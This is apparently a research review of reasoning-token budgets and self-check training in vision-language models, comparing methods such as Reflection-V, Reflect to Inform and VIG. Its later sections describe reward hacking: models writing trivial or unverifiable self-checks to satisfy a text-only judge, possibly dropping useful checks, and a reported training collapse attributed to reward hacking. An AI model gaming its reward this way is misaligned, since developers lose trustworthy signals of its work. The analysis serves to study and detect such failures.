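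Lin and colleagues tested newer models, including Qwen3.8-27B, on 40 kinds of decision about images and 32 about video. Each of the 13 models with a reasoning mode wrote one trace of up to 2,048 tokens per question. To test smaller budgets, the researchers cut that trace at shorter lengths, closed it and read off the probability of each answer option. For comparison, they used d3, a model derived from Qwen3.8-27B that answers without writing any text.

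Without reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B answered 64.8% of the image questions correctly and d3 answered 69.7%. With the full budget, Qwen3.8-27B overtook d3 by at most 1.8 points after an average of about 400 reasoning tokens per question, so reasoning raised its accuracy by 4.9 to 6.7 points. On video, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B started at 66.0% and used about 1,200 tokens to pass d3's 66.9%, also by at most 1.8 points. It therefore used about three times as many tokens as Qwen3.8-27B did on images, for a gain of only 0.9 to 2.7 points.

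Reasoning hardly helped on some tasks. On yes/no questions about whether objects would touch or a car would crash, where guessing gives 50%, no model exceeded 58% at any budget. The best score for counting repeated actions in a video rose only from 28.6% to 30.2%. But in games, reasoning raised Qwen3.8-27B's progress from 8.1% to 28.0% on BALROG, a collection of text and graphical games, and from 34.6% to 49.3% on a set of browser games. The model wrote an average of 1,636 tokens per decision, and a game takes many decisions.

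Reasoning also made the models' probabilities worse. Lin and colleagues measured these with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth. On a yes/no question, a model that gives the wrong option 60% scores 0.72, and one that gives it 95% scores about 1.8. Reasoning worsened the score for 10 of the 13 models on images and for 12 on video. Where accuracy also rose, the model must have become too confident in its remaining errors. This matters because one argument for self-checks is that they show which answers to trust. However, each probability came from a single trace, and averaging over several traces might give better probabilities.

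Longer reasoning doesn't always hurt perception. *PerceptionComp* (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash between 1,024 and 8,192 tokens for complex questions about videos, and accuracy rose with each increase. These questions require the model to keep track of several objects, times and conditions, so it has intermediate results to write down. The need for such notes seems to be a better guide to when longer reasoning helps than the label "perception".

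### Limits, cut-offs and tokens spent

A token budget is an upper limit, and models may use much less. *ReasonLab* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, found that models at a medium reasoning setting used an average of 590 to 1,611 reasoning tokens, or 7% to 20% of their budget. Switching reasoning on brought one large gain, followed by a long plateau. Raising a limit that a model never approaches can't change its answers, so a study should report the tokens used as well as the limit.

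A limit that is too tight can also lower accuracy, regardless of the quality of the reasoning, by cutting responses off before they give an answer. In *Test-Time Scaling for Small VLMs on Multilingual Visual MCQ* (2026), raising the limit from about 1,000 to 2,000 tokens increased accuracy by 3.7 points because fewer traces ended before the model had named an option. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) found that models with larger budgets could handle diagram questions with much larger numerical answers, partly because more responses finished within the limit.

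A model that runs out of tokens before answering may not finish if given a few more, since it may just keep reasoning. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) estimates that 512 more tokens would have raised accuracy by at most 2 points on a set of unfinished traces. Making the model stop and extract an answer raised accuracy from 37.5% to 68.8%, although this procedure also changed the prompt format, among other things. Comparisons at equal budgets should therefore force an answer from every unfinished trace and report how many there were.

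Lin and colleagues did force an answer, but their results at the smallest budgets show another problem. When its reasoning was cut after 128 tokens, DiffusionGemma, a model from Google's Gemma family, scored more than 13 points lower than with no reasoning. It had started a long trace without being told that the rest would be cut. A model told in advance that it had 128 tokens might have used them better, so cutting a long trace tests the value of its later parts rather than how well the model can reason briefly.

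### What a second pass buys

None of these budgets separates self-checks from the first attempt at a solution. Sammani and colleagues came closer to doing so by testing self-refinement, in which the model answers step by step and then receives a prompt to improve its answer. Across seven Qwen models and five benchmarks, this roughly doubled the time per question over step-by-step answers alone. Accuracy fell in 25 of the 35 model-benchmark pairs and rose in 10.

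The average change was +1.1 points on LogicVista, −1.6 on WeMath and −9.0 on RealWorldQA. The RealWorldQA drop comes mostly from the three Qwen2.5-VL models, which each lost about 17 or 18 points. A drop so large and so similar at three sizes may have a simple cause, such as answers in the wrong format. The four Qwen3-VL models lost 1.4 to 3.4 points on RealWorldQA despite taking twice the time. Prompting a model to improve an answer implies that something is wrong with it, so checks that a model starts itself might break fewer correct answers.

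The same researchers also had the models solve each question several times independently and took the most frequent answer. This improved on a single step-by-step answer in 31 of the 35 combinations, but took seven to nine times as long, so the comparison with self-refinement isn't at equal running time. Two independent attempts would take as long as self-refinement, but if they disagreed, there would be no majority. More attempts also stop helping eventually. In *Test-Time Scaling for Small VLMs on Multilingual Visual MCQ*, going from 8 to 16 attempts added only 0.15 points.

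*VisRef* (2026) compared independent attempts with putting selected parts of the image back into the model's input while it reasons. With a budget of 14,000 reasoning tokens, InternVL3.5-8B was around 6% more accurate with the second method on MMStar, a general benchmark of questions about images. A similar comparison could test self-checks by stopping each trace at its first candidate answer, then giving the model the same number of further tokens to check its work, make a fresh attempt, or reason with the image reinserted. The reinserted image tokens should count towards the total, because the model has to process them too.

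## Training models to check less or check better

Developers can train a model to look at the image again when that would help, or to leave out text that adds nothing. Both need a reward, which usually measures something simpler than whether a self-check was useful, such as attention to the image or a judge's opinion of the text, so each method also tests how well its measure works.

### Building second looks into the training data

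Reflection-V, the model from *Look Again, Think Slowly*, was trained on examples that two other models generated together. QwQ-32B, a text-only reasoning model, got visual details by querying Qwen2.5-VL-72B. After each exchange, QwQ-32B attempted an answer. If the answer was wrong, a program discarded it and started another exchange. The researchers removed examples that succeeded after one exchange, because they contained no second look at the image. A language model then joined what remained of each example into a continuous trace.

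The prompt for this last step suggested phrases such as "Wait" and "Let's check the image again", so a count of these phrases would probably rise after training whether or not the model checked anything. Because the program discarded wrong answers, the examples mostly show a model collecting more details rather than withdrawing an answer.

The examples came from about 3,200 questions. After fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on them, the researchers used group relative policy optimization (GRPO) on another 16,000 questions. They added a bonus for sustained attention to the image:

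$$r_v = \frac{\text{attention to the image in the second half of the trace}}{\text{attention to the image in the first half}}$$

The bonus is the ratio of attention to the image in the second half of the response to attention in the first half. If the answer is correct, half of the bonus is added to the total reward. For example, if attention falls by 60% between the halves, the bonus adds 0.2 to the reward for a correct answer. A model could increase the ratio by attending less to the image at the start, but Reflection-V doesn't seem to have done so. Its attention to the image started higher than the original model's and fell more slowly.

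The table averages the accuracy of different versions over five benchmarks.

| Version of the 7B model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full training | 56.4% |
| Without the attention bonus | 55.2% |
| Without the starting examples | 52.6% |
| Without either | 51.8% |
| Starting examples based on image captions | 52.2% |

The starting examples made the largest difference. In the last row, the researchers replaced them with examples, built from the same source data, in which a model reasoned from a caption. The model trained on the original examples scored about 4 points higher, which is evidence that repeated exchanges made better training material. But the exchanges also supplied more visual details, so the model may have learned to read the image better on its first attempt. The attention bonus added only 1.2 points.

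One published trace shows why correct answers aren't enough to identify good self-checks. Reflection-V is asked where the sun might be in a diagram of a planet's elliptical orbit. It writes "Let's check the image again", notes that point B is on the major axis, argues that B can't be a focus, and then chooses B anyway. The answer is correct, and the paper presents the trace as a case of successful visual reflection.

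### Rewarding the self-check itself

Other methods target self-checks more directly. VL-Rethinker (2025) forces the model to rethink during training, and SRPO (2025) explicitly rewards self-checks. Practice at rethinking evidently doesn't prevent a model from abandoning correct answers, since VL-Rethinker did this more often than the other four models in Caldarella and colleagues' tests on MMStar. DualMind-VLM, which adapts its answer length to the question, did it least often. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either training method.

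In *Reflect to Inform*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a self-check part of every answer. Their version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B writes its initial reasoning, then a reflection block, then its final answer.

To create training examples, they sampled eight answers to each question from the original model. They then gave the model its own reasoning and the image again, with one of three instructions:

- If all eight answers were correct, the model had to add supporting visual details.
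- If only some were correct, it had to recheck the reasoning behind the correct ones.
- For the wrong answers to those same questions, it had to find and repair the error.

Questions with eight wrong answers were left out, and only reflections that led to a correct answer were kept. The instruction to repair an error warned the model that its reasoning might contain "visual hallucinations or logical errors". The choice of instruction depended on the answer key, so the model had a hint it won't have in ordinary use.

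Lv and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 80,000 examples and then used reinforcement learning on about 60,000 questions. The reward was

$$R = 0.6\,R_{\text{accuracy}} + 0.4\,R_{\text{reflection}} + 0.4\,R_{\text{format}}$$

The format term is zero for a well-formed response and negative otherwise. The reflection term is 1 if a judge finds at least one self-check that appears to return to the image and adds new, relevant information. The judge is Qwen2.5-72B, a text-only model that is told in its prompt that it can't see the image. It can therefore reward a convincing report of a second look without being able to verify it.

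A well-formed response receives a reward of 1.0 for a correct answer with an accepted self-check, 0.6 for a correct answer without one, and 0.4 for a wrong answer with one. Suppose the model writes ten correct responses to a question and the judge accepts the self-checks in seven. The average reward is 0.88, so the accepted responses are 0.12 above it and the others 0.28 below. Training then favours the responses with accepted self-checks, even though all ten answers were correct.

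| Stage of training | V*-Bench | MathVista | MathVerse | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.4% | 68.2% | 49.2% | 83.7% |
| After fine-tuning on the examples | 80.1% | 69.2% | 49.6% | 87.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 83.8% | 71.0% | 52.5% | 88.7% |
| After a second round of fine-tuning | 84.3% | 71.2% | 53.1% | 88.8% |

The second round of fine-tuning used about 12,000 examples, including questions that the model had only learned to solve during reinforcement learning.

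Lv and colleagues describe the reflection reward as an "essential driver" of the gains from reinforcement learning. But that stage also rewarded correct answers, and none of their comparisons removes only the reflection reward. Part of the improvement on V*-Bench, which tests finding small details in large images, may come from training on similar questions, since a third of the reinforcement-learning questions came from a dataset by the researchers who created that benchmark.

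The paper also classifies self-checks in 100 traces from each of six benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, almost none of the checks fell into the "no gain" category, which covers redundant paraphrases. This is encouraging, but the reward had trained the model to avoid text that looks like paraphrase, so an independent judge with access to the image would have to confirm that the new details were true.

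Another test measured how predictable the self-checks were. Their average surprise was 1.08, compared with 0.66 for a rival model. Lv and colleagues interpret the higher value as a sign of new visual evidence, but an invented detail can also be hard to predict.

### Repairing descriptions without training

*Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) separates finding an error from repairing it. The method runs while a model answers and doesn't change its weights. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much stronger model, looks for the first step that misdescribes the image. The original model then rewrites that step, with up to three attempts, and continues from there.

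Claude 4 Sonnet measured the share of image descriptions that were wrong. On 300 test traces, its error counts correlated at 0.69 with human counts, which is acceptable but leaves room for mistakes. The table gives the results for four 7B reasoning models.

| Model and benchmark | Wrong descriptions, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL, MMEvalPro | 13.4% → 4.8% | 78.7% → 82.8% |
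| ThinkLite-VL, HallusionBench | 22.0% → 7.9% | 55.3% → 64.3% |
| ThinkLite-VL, MMVP | 8.4% → 1.7% | 35.0% → 39.7% |
| OpenVLThinker, MMVP | 11.8% → 2.3% | 50.7% → 47.7% |
| Ocean-R1, MMVP | 8.2% → 1.4% | 41.3% → 41.7% |
| MM-Eureka, MMVP | 6.9% → 3.1% | 30.7% → 37.3% |

The share of wrong descriptions fell in every case, but OpenVLThinker's accuracy on MMVP also fell by 3 points. MMVP has only 300 questions, so that loss is nine questions and could be chance. The true drop in wrong descriptions may be somewhat smaller than measured, because the detector and the judge are both Claude models and may miss the same errors.

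The method depended heavily on the outside detector to reduce wrong descriptions. When ThinkLite-VL had to find its own errors on MMVP, wrong descriptions fell only from 8.4% to 6.5%, and accuracy fell from 35.0% to 33.3%. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the detector, wrong descriptions fell to 2.1%, but accuracy was only 32.0%, so more accurate descriptions didn't guarantee more correct answers.

Even when an outside detector flagged the steps to repair, the models failed to fix 40% of them within three attempts. Of 5,532 flagged steps, they fixed 2,096 on the first attempt and 1,219 on the second or third, leaving 2,217 unfixed. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that the models lacked the visual knowledge to get these steps right. If so, training a model to check more often would only add failed attempts.

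### Rewarding words that depend on the image

In *VIG*, Luo, Yi and colleagues (2026) wanted to shorten traces by removing text that doesn't use the image. In one of their examples, a rectangle has an area of 10 cm² and a side labelled 5 cm. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking generates 823 tokens questioning the label and concludes that none of the options is correct. After training with their method, the model reads the label, divides the area by 5 cm, and answers correctly in 105 tokens.

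VIG stands for visual information gain. It measures how much the image reduces the model's uncertainty about the next token. The program runs the model over the same trace twice, once with the image and once without it, and calculates the entropy of the predictions at each position:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v \qquad\qquad \text{VIG} = H_{\text{without image}} - H_{\text{with image}}$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is zero when the model gives one token all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens.

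Suppose the next token is the height of a bar in a chart. Without the image, the model gives ten values equal probability, for an entropy of $\ln 10$, or 2.30. With the image, it gives 45 a probability of 90% and 40 the remaining 10%, which lowers the entropy to 0.33, a gain of 1.97. If the model later repeats that the bar is 45, it can predict the number from its own text without the image, so the gain is close to zero.

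This makes the measure good at detecting repeated image descriptions, but a careful second look that confirms the 45 also scores almost zero. A check that starts to correct an error can score even lower. Suppose the model first misread the bar as 40. When it returns to the bar, it would repeat 40 with 99% probability if it had only the text, which gives an entropy of about 0.06. With the image, it is evenly split between 40 and 45, which gives an entropy of 0.69. The gain is therefore about −0.6, even though the image has begun to expose the error.

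If the image leads the model to predict 45 with certainty, the gain is still near zero because both predictions are confident, even though they favour different numbers. Luo and colleagues report negative gains for fewer than 1% of tokens and attribute them to estimation errors. Some of those tokens might be repairs, which are also rare.

The reward is the sum of 1 point for a correct answer, the average gain over the trace, and a small format term. It does not penalize length directly, but text with a low gain lowers the average. Suppose a 100-token solution has an average gain of 0.20, and the model adds a 100-token recheck with an average of 0.02, which lowers the average for the whole trace to 0.11. The recheck then raises the expected reward only if it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than 9 percentage points. In *First Try Matters*, checking added far less than that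 to the accuracy of text-only models. A reward like this could therefore train a model to drop checks that help.

The self-checks that remained after training didn't have especially low gains. Luo and colleagues sorted 70,754 sentences from their trained 8B model into four types.

| Type of sentence | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Refers to the image | 0.153 |
| Opening remark or self-check | 0.106 |
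| Other | 0.088 |
| Algebra or arithmetic | 0.065 |

Self-checks that mention the image belong to the first row, so the reward puts more pressure on calculation than on typical self-checks, at least in this model's traces. The paper doesn't give the same count for the model before training, so it isn't clear whether self-checks became rarer.

### Shorter and more accurate, with a token limit

Luo and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL-Thinking on 2,948 questions. They compared their reward with plain GRPO, which rewarded only format and correct answers, and with several ways of controlling length. L1 rewards the model for keeping to a target length, while ThinkPrune gradually tightens a token limit during training. The table gives averages over six benchmarks.

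| Training | 4B accuracy | 4B tokens | 8B accuracy | 8B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.61% | 2,770 | 58.54% | 2,249 |
| Plain GRPO | 58.64% | 2,436 | 62.88% | 1,975 |
| L1 | 59.39% | 2,304 | 62.41% | 1,952 |
| ThinkPrune | 59.07% | 2,327 | 62.55% | 1,921 |
| VIG | 62.15% | 1,427 | 64.92% | 1,524 |

Plain GRPO accounts for about two thirds of the 8B model's total accuracy gain. Compared with plain GRPO, VIG raised accuracy by a further 2 points and cut another 451 tokens. Its extra forward pass without the image increased training time by 17%.

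The accuracy gain may come from finishing within the token limit more often, rather than from better reasoning. The tests stopped responses at 4,096 tokens, and 31.5% of the 8B model's responses reached that limit. A model that learns to finish sooner will get more questions right simply because it submits an answer. When the researchers allowed about 8,000 tokens, the accuracy differences between the training methods narrowed, while VIG kept its length advantage. At the 2B size, 53% of responses reached the limit, and VIG's small accuracy lead wasn't statistically significant.

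Traces also got shorter outside mathematics. The 4B model's average trace fell from 784 to 374 tokens on RealWorldQA and from 587 to 201 on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images. Accuracy rose by less than a point on each benchmark, which Luo and colleagues treat as preserved accuracy rather than an improvement.

To test whether the image comparison mattered, they trained another 8B model with a reward for being confident when it had the image. Compared with plain GRPO, this shortened traces on five of the benchmarks from 1,751 to 1,441 tokens but lowered accuracy from 69.33% to 68.21%. VIG shortened traces to 1,297 tokens and raised accuracy to 71.37%. So rewarding confidence alone produced much of the shortening, but not the gain in accuracy.

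They also separated questions that the original model could answer without the image from those where it needed the image. VIG beat plain GRPO by 1.49 points on the first group and 2.82 on the second. This fits the idea that the reward improves the use of visual evidence, though VIG also helped on questions that didn't require the image.

To see what kind of text has a low gain, the researchers deleted half of the sentences from the model's completed traces on WeMath and had it answer from what remained.

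| Half deleted | Accuracy with plain GRPO traces | Accuracy with VIG traces |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with the lowest gain | 80.00% | 72.36% |
| Random sentences | 79.48% | 77.41% |
| Sentences with the highest gain | 75.92% | 80.75% |

Deleting the low-gain half of the ordinary traces did no apparent harm compared with the model's normal accuracy of 79.20%. After VIG training, deleting the low-gain sentences did the most damage because many of them contained necessary calculations. The high-gain sentences were easier to replace because the model could read the same values from the image again. A low-gain sentence therefore isn't necessarily redundant. A researcher could study self-checks specifically by repeating the test and deleting only the self-checks.

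### Better first attempts or better checks?

A model's final accuracy is the accuracy of its first candidate answer plus the net gain from later reasoning. Training can improve either part. Suppose training raises first-answer accuracy from 60% to 66% and final accuracy from 61% to 68%. Of the 7-point rise in final accuracy, 6 points come from better first answers and 1 comes from better checking.

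None of the training studies reports results for first attempts and checks separately. Reflection-V shows that the choice of starting examples matters by comparing its own with caption-based ones, and it isolates the effect of the attention reward by removing it. Both comparisons, however, measure only final accuracy. Luo and colleagues' controls separate visual information from mere confidence, but they don't separate first attempts from checks.

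The method in *Journey Before Destination* comes closer to isolating the effect of checking because it leaves the model's weights unchanged, so its gains can't come from a generally better ability to read images. But the outside detector also gives the model information. When only two descriptions are plausible, learning that one is wrong may reveal the answer. The result therefore shows what a model can do with outside help, and is weaker evidence about checks the model starts itself.

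The format in *Reflect to Inform* would make a direct test easy. A program could stop each response before the reflection block, force an answer, and compare it with the answer the model gives after the block. This would produce repair and break rates without needing a judge to find the self-checks. Running the same questions through the original model would show how much the first attempts had improved.

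That comparison with the original model matters because training could make first attempts worse. When Lv and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a repaired trace, they trained it to reproduce the initial error as well as the repair. A model trained this way might repair more errors simply because it makes more.

In one of their examples, the model corrects an error only after the second round of fine-tuning. A chord of length 10 in a circle makes an angle of 45° at the circumference, and the question asks for the diameter. Both before and after that round, the model first gives the radii as 5, which is wrong. Before it, the reflection block does not identify the error, and the model reaches the correct option through contradictory reasoning. Afterwards, the model identifies that radii of 5 would violate the Pythagorean theorem and calculates the correct diameter, $10\sqrt{2}$. Because both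 final answers are correct, accuracy alone would score the two responses equally.

Researchers can also prevent the trained model from checking, as Long and colleagues did with text-only models, and measure how much accuracy it loses. If a multimodal model gained 5 points from training on self-checks but lost only 1 when it couldn't use them, most of the improvement probably came from something other than the checks.

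### How a score fails as a reward

A measure that works on ordinary traces can stop working once a model has been rewarded for scoring well on it. MME-CoT's reflection quality would be especially easy to exploit because it gives a score of 100 to models that don't check, so a model trained on it could learn to stop checking. If the reward required at least one self-check, the model could meet the requirement by confirming something obvious.

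A penalty for cue words such as "wait" has a similar weakness, because a model could keep checking but use different words. These studies did not observe this. The training data for Reflection-V had the opposite bias, because its prompt encouraged adding such phrases.

A sample from *Reflect to Inform* gives some direct evidence that the "new insights" from reflection can be trivial. The model lists the values from a chart of average wages over several years and correctly identifies 2019 as the highest. In the reflection block, it then reports as a new detail that 2019 is slightly higher than 2018. This follows from what the model has already established, yet *Reflect to Inform* presents it as an example of reflection that enriches the reasoning. A single chosen sample can't show how common this is, but it shows that a self-check may pass as informative while adding very little.

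The same study found that accuracy peaked after about 100 steps of reinforcement learning and collapsed beyond 150. Lv and colleagues call this reward hacking, where a model raises its reward without doing what the developer wanted. That is plausible, but unstable training could also explain the collapse. Distinguishing the two would require knowing whether the reflection reward stayed high as accuracy fell, and what the self-checks contained by then. Response length settled at about 600 tokens, which is evidence against endless repetition. The model could still have been writing short, trivial checks, since one accepted check was enough for the full reflection reward.

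Visual information gain (VIG) has other loopholes. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a confidently invented reading can score as highly as a correct one. Irrelevant readings might also score well. In the puppies' tongues question, a sentence about the orange blanket could have a high gain because the model couldn't guess the colour without the photograph. MME-CoT's relevance rate would penalise that sentence, so the two measures could be useful together. The sharp drop in trace length suggests that the VIG models didn't do much padding of this kind. Doubling the weight of the VIG reward lowered the 8B model's accuracy from 64.92% to 64.30% and made traces slightly longer.

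Rewards for shorter traces may remove useful checks along with redundant ones. Of VIG's six main benchmarks, MathVision had the longest traces and was the only one where other methods led in accuracy at both the 4B and 8B sizes, though the differences were less than a point and within the noise. Luo and colleagues suggest that the reward may have cut some useful exploration on these harder problems.

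A developer can look for these failures during training by tracking metrics that the reward doesn't include. Every 50 steps, for example, they could measure the repair and break rates on a fixed set of questions and repeat the image-editing test on a sample of visual self-checks. If the judge accepts more self-checks but the model doesn't repair more errors or detect more image changes, the model is probably learning to satisfy the judge.
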